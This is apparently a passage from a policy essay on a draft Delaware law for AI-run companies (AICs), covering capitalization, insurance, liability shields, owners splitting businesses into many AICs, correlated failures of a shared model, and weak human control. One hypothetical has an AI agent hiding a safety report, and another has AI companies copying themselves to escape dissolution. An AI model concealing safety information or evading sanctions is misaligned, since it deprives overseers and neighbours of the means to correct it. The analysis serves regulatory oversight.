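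Even a successful company could have so little money, because the draft lets it pay its profits to the member every year as long as it stays adequately capitalized. The fire would count as a possible liability, but accountants might reasonably value a 2% chance of owing $10 million at $200,000. A company with $1 million could then pass the capitalization test if the Secretary of State had set a low minimum.

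An AI that reasons well about ethics might buy the sprinklers anyway, because it could give the neighbours' interests the same weight as the member's and conclude that halving the neighbours' risk is well worth $60,000. Across 1,000 such companies, managers with good values would cut the expected number of fires from 20 a year to 10. People who think only accountability matters tend to undervalue this large benefit.

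But the neighbours of the other ten warehouses would be no better off. Each fire does $10 million of damage and the company can pay only $1 million, so the victims bear the other $9 million.

A very conscientious AI would anticipate this and take out insurance. With the sprinklers in place, full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year, bringing the total for both to at least $160,000. Doing nothing would cost the company an expected $20,000. The precautions would therefore cost the member at least $140,000 a year more than doing nothing, and the draft lets the member retrain or replace the agent. Human managers also face pressure to avoid such costs, but they can resign and tell a newspaper why. Unless the law rewards good behaviour, members will tend to choose agents that don't insist on it.

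Lawmakers have simple ways to make the sprinklers worth buying. If an AIC had to keep at least $6 million at stake, the sprinklers would save it at least as much as they cost, though a fire could still leave the victims $4 million short. Compulsory insurance would work better. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 million would charge about $200,000 without the sprinklers and $100,000 with them, so even a selfish company would install them, and the neighbours would be paid after a fire. This works only if the insurer can check the sprinklers, and it is much harder to check whether an AI manager will behave well.

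The Delaware draft might already contain a stronger remedy, perhaps by accident. It requires the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and it lets a creditor enforce this duty. After the fire, the company owes $10 million and has $1 million, so it isn't adequately capitalized. Read literally, the draft would let the neighbours make the member supply the missing $9 million.

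That would destroy the shield, and under another clause the member isn't liable for the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", solely because it is the member. Zeberkiewicz and the sponsors clearly intend the shield to work, so a court might well follow that clause instead. Legislators should settle the point before they vote. If the duty to add capital stands, the neighbours are protected for as long as the member has money, but the main reason for forming an AIC largely disappears.

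### One company or ten

Even a sensible minimum for each company may fail if owners can have as many companies as they like. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, highly recommends a paper on this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats legal personality for AI as a form of limited liability and asks when it leaves anyone enough reason to be careful. Unlike ordinary companies, additional AI companies cost almost nothing to create.

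Suppose the battery business has ten warehouses and $10 million. As one company, it has $10 million to lose in any fire, so it buys sprinklers for every warehouse. Its owner then divides it into ten AICs, each with one warehouse and $1 million. The batteries and the total capital are the same, but no company has a reason to buy sprinklers, and after a fire the neighbours can collect $1 million instead of $10 million. A human business could try this too, as the New York taxi owner did, but ten companies usually need managers, accounts and meetings, while the same agent could run ten AICs as easily as one.

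The sandbox would slow this down, because each new test needs its own application and the committee could refuse an owner who applied ten times for what was plainly one business. But Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move AICs out of the sandbox and into ordinary state law if the trial goes well. Ten companies might then cost little more than $1,000 a year each. Zucca proposes adding up the liability of all the companies under common control, so that the neighbours could claim against the whole $10 million. This seems clearly right, but the draft has no such rule.

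Many companies may also run on the same model, a problem the 10,000 trusts had too. If 1,000 AICs all use one model, and an update causes it to stop responding to a certain kind of temperature warning, their warehouses may all catch fire in the same hot week. At $10 million of damage per warehouse, the total would be $10 billion. The companies would have $1 billion between them, leaving $9 billion unpaid.

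Only the developer could have prevented this by correcting a single mistake, but Zucca argues that under current rules developers bear only a small part of the harm their defects cause. Zucca thinks developers would have enough reason to be careful only if they bore nearly all of the loss that the companies can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work a developer does, the developer should bear the full harm.

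Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the seller keep at least 5% of the risk. In the warehouse example, a developer with a 5% share of the unpaid loss would owe $450 million, and the victims would still be missing more than $8.5 billion. The victims also never agreed to the risk, whereas investors choose what to buy and can ask for a lower price.

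Even strict capital rules may not help with shared failures. Insurance regulators often require companies to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200 (99.5% of cases). If the hot week is a one-in-a-thousand event, the rule doesn't cover it. A developer or company that prevented it would need no less capital than one that didn't, so the rule barely rewards prevention. Zucca wants regulators to consider what behavior a capital rule encourages, as well as whether companies can survive.

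The Delaware draft requires a summary of the agent's training but places no duties on whoever trained it, unless the developer is also the member. This is the draft's most serious omission. The EU's new product liability rules would at least let the residents of the flats claim against a manufacturer for injuries and damaged homes if the model was defective. An agent with better values would reduce the ordinary risks in each warehouse, but if the defect is in the model that all the agents share, their values may well fail at the same time.

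### Companies that copy themselves

Under the draft, an AIC can't be the member of another AIC, apparently to stop AI companies from creating more AI companies. But an AIC can do anything "necessary or convenient" for its business, which might include buying an ordinary limited liability company, and an ordinary Delaware company can be the member of an AIC. So one AI company might own a second through an ordinary company that appears to be run by people. In the sandbox, the committee would have to approve the second company and could ask who was behind it, but under ordinary company law probably nobody would ask.

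Copying also weakens the draft's harshest sanction. Suppose the Secretary of State dissolves the battery company because its agent hid a safety report. The same software could be managing 40 other AICs that afternoon, and a new one by the end of the month. British courts can ban a person from running any company for up to 15 years. The equivalent for AI would be to ban a model from managing AICs anywhere until its developer had shown that the fault was gone. The committee could perhaps do this by refusing applications, but it would need to know which model each company used and decide when an updated version counts as a different manager. Banning both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 for what one of them did would be hard to justify, because they behaved so differently.

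The company solves one of the problems that copying caused for accountability. It was hard to find anything in Mythos 5 that could be held accountable next month for what one run had done. An AIC would keep the same name, debts and records even if its member replaced the agent every week. But this makes the company accountable over time without making the agent any more accountable. In ten years, the grandchild with the lost trust fund could sue the company but not the software that chose the bonds.

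Hoel and Aguirre fear that running companies would lead AI to gain further rights. There is some support for this in Delaware, where officials describe a temporary trial that they hope will become permanent law. But an AIC's powers belong to the company, and its human-owned member could dissolve it at any time, so the arrangement is still far from creating an AI that nobody can overrule.

Hoel's worry about AI systems outnumbering human voters is harder to answer. No one has proposed giving AICs a vote, but American companies can already spend money on election campaigns. A few thousand AI-run companies with the same model and similar interests could have a lot of influence, and it might take some time for anyone to notice that they were acting alike. They wouldn't need to conspire, because agents using the same model would often reach the same conclusions on their own.

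Of the safeguards that Hoel and Aguirre want, the draft would provide registration numbers for AICs and records of what each agent did. It is weakest on human control. The member must be an organisation while the sandbox lasts, and the only humans it has to name are a point of contact for the committee and a representative who acts for it. Neither has to understand the agent or answer personally for what it does. Requiring one named human who could stop the company, and who had to explain its conduct when asked, would add very little burden. But that human would need real control over the agent, or they would take the blame for a system they didn't really control, as Vasquez did.
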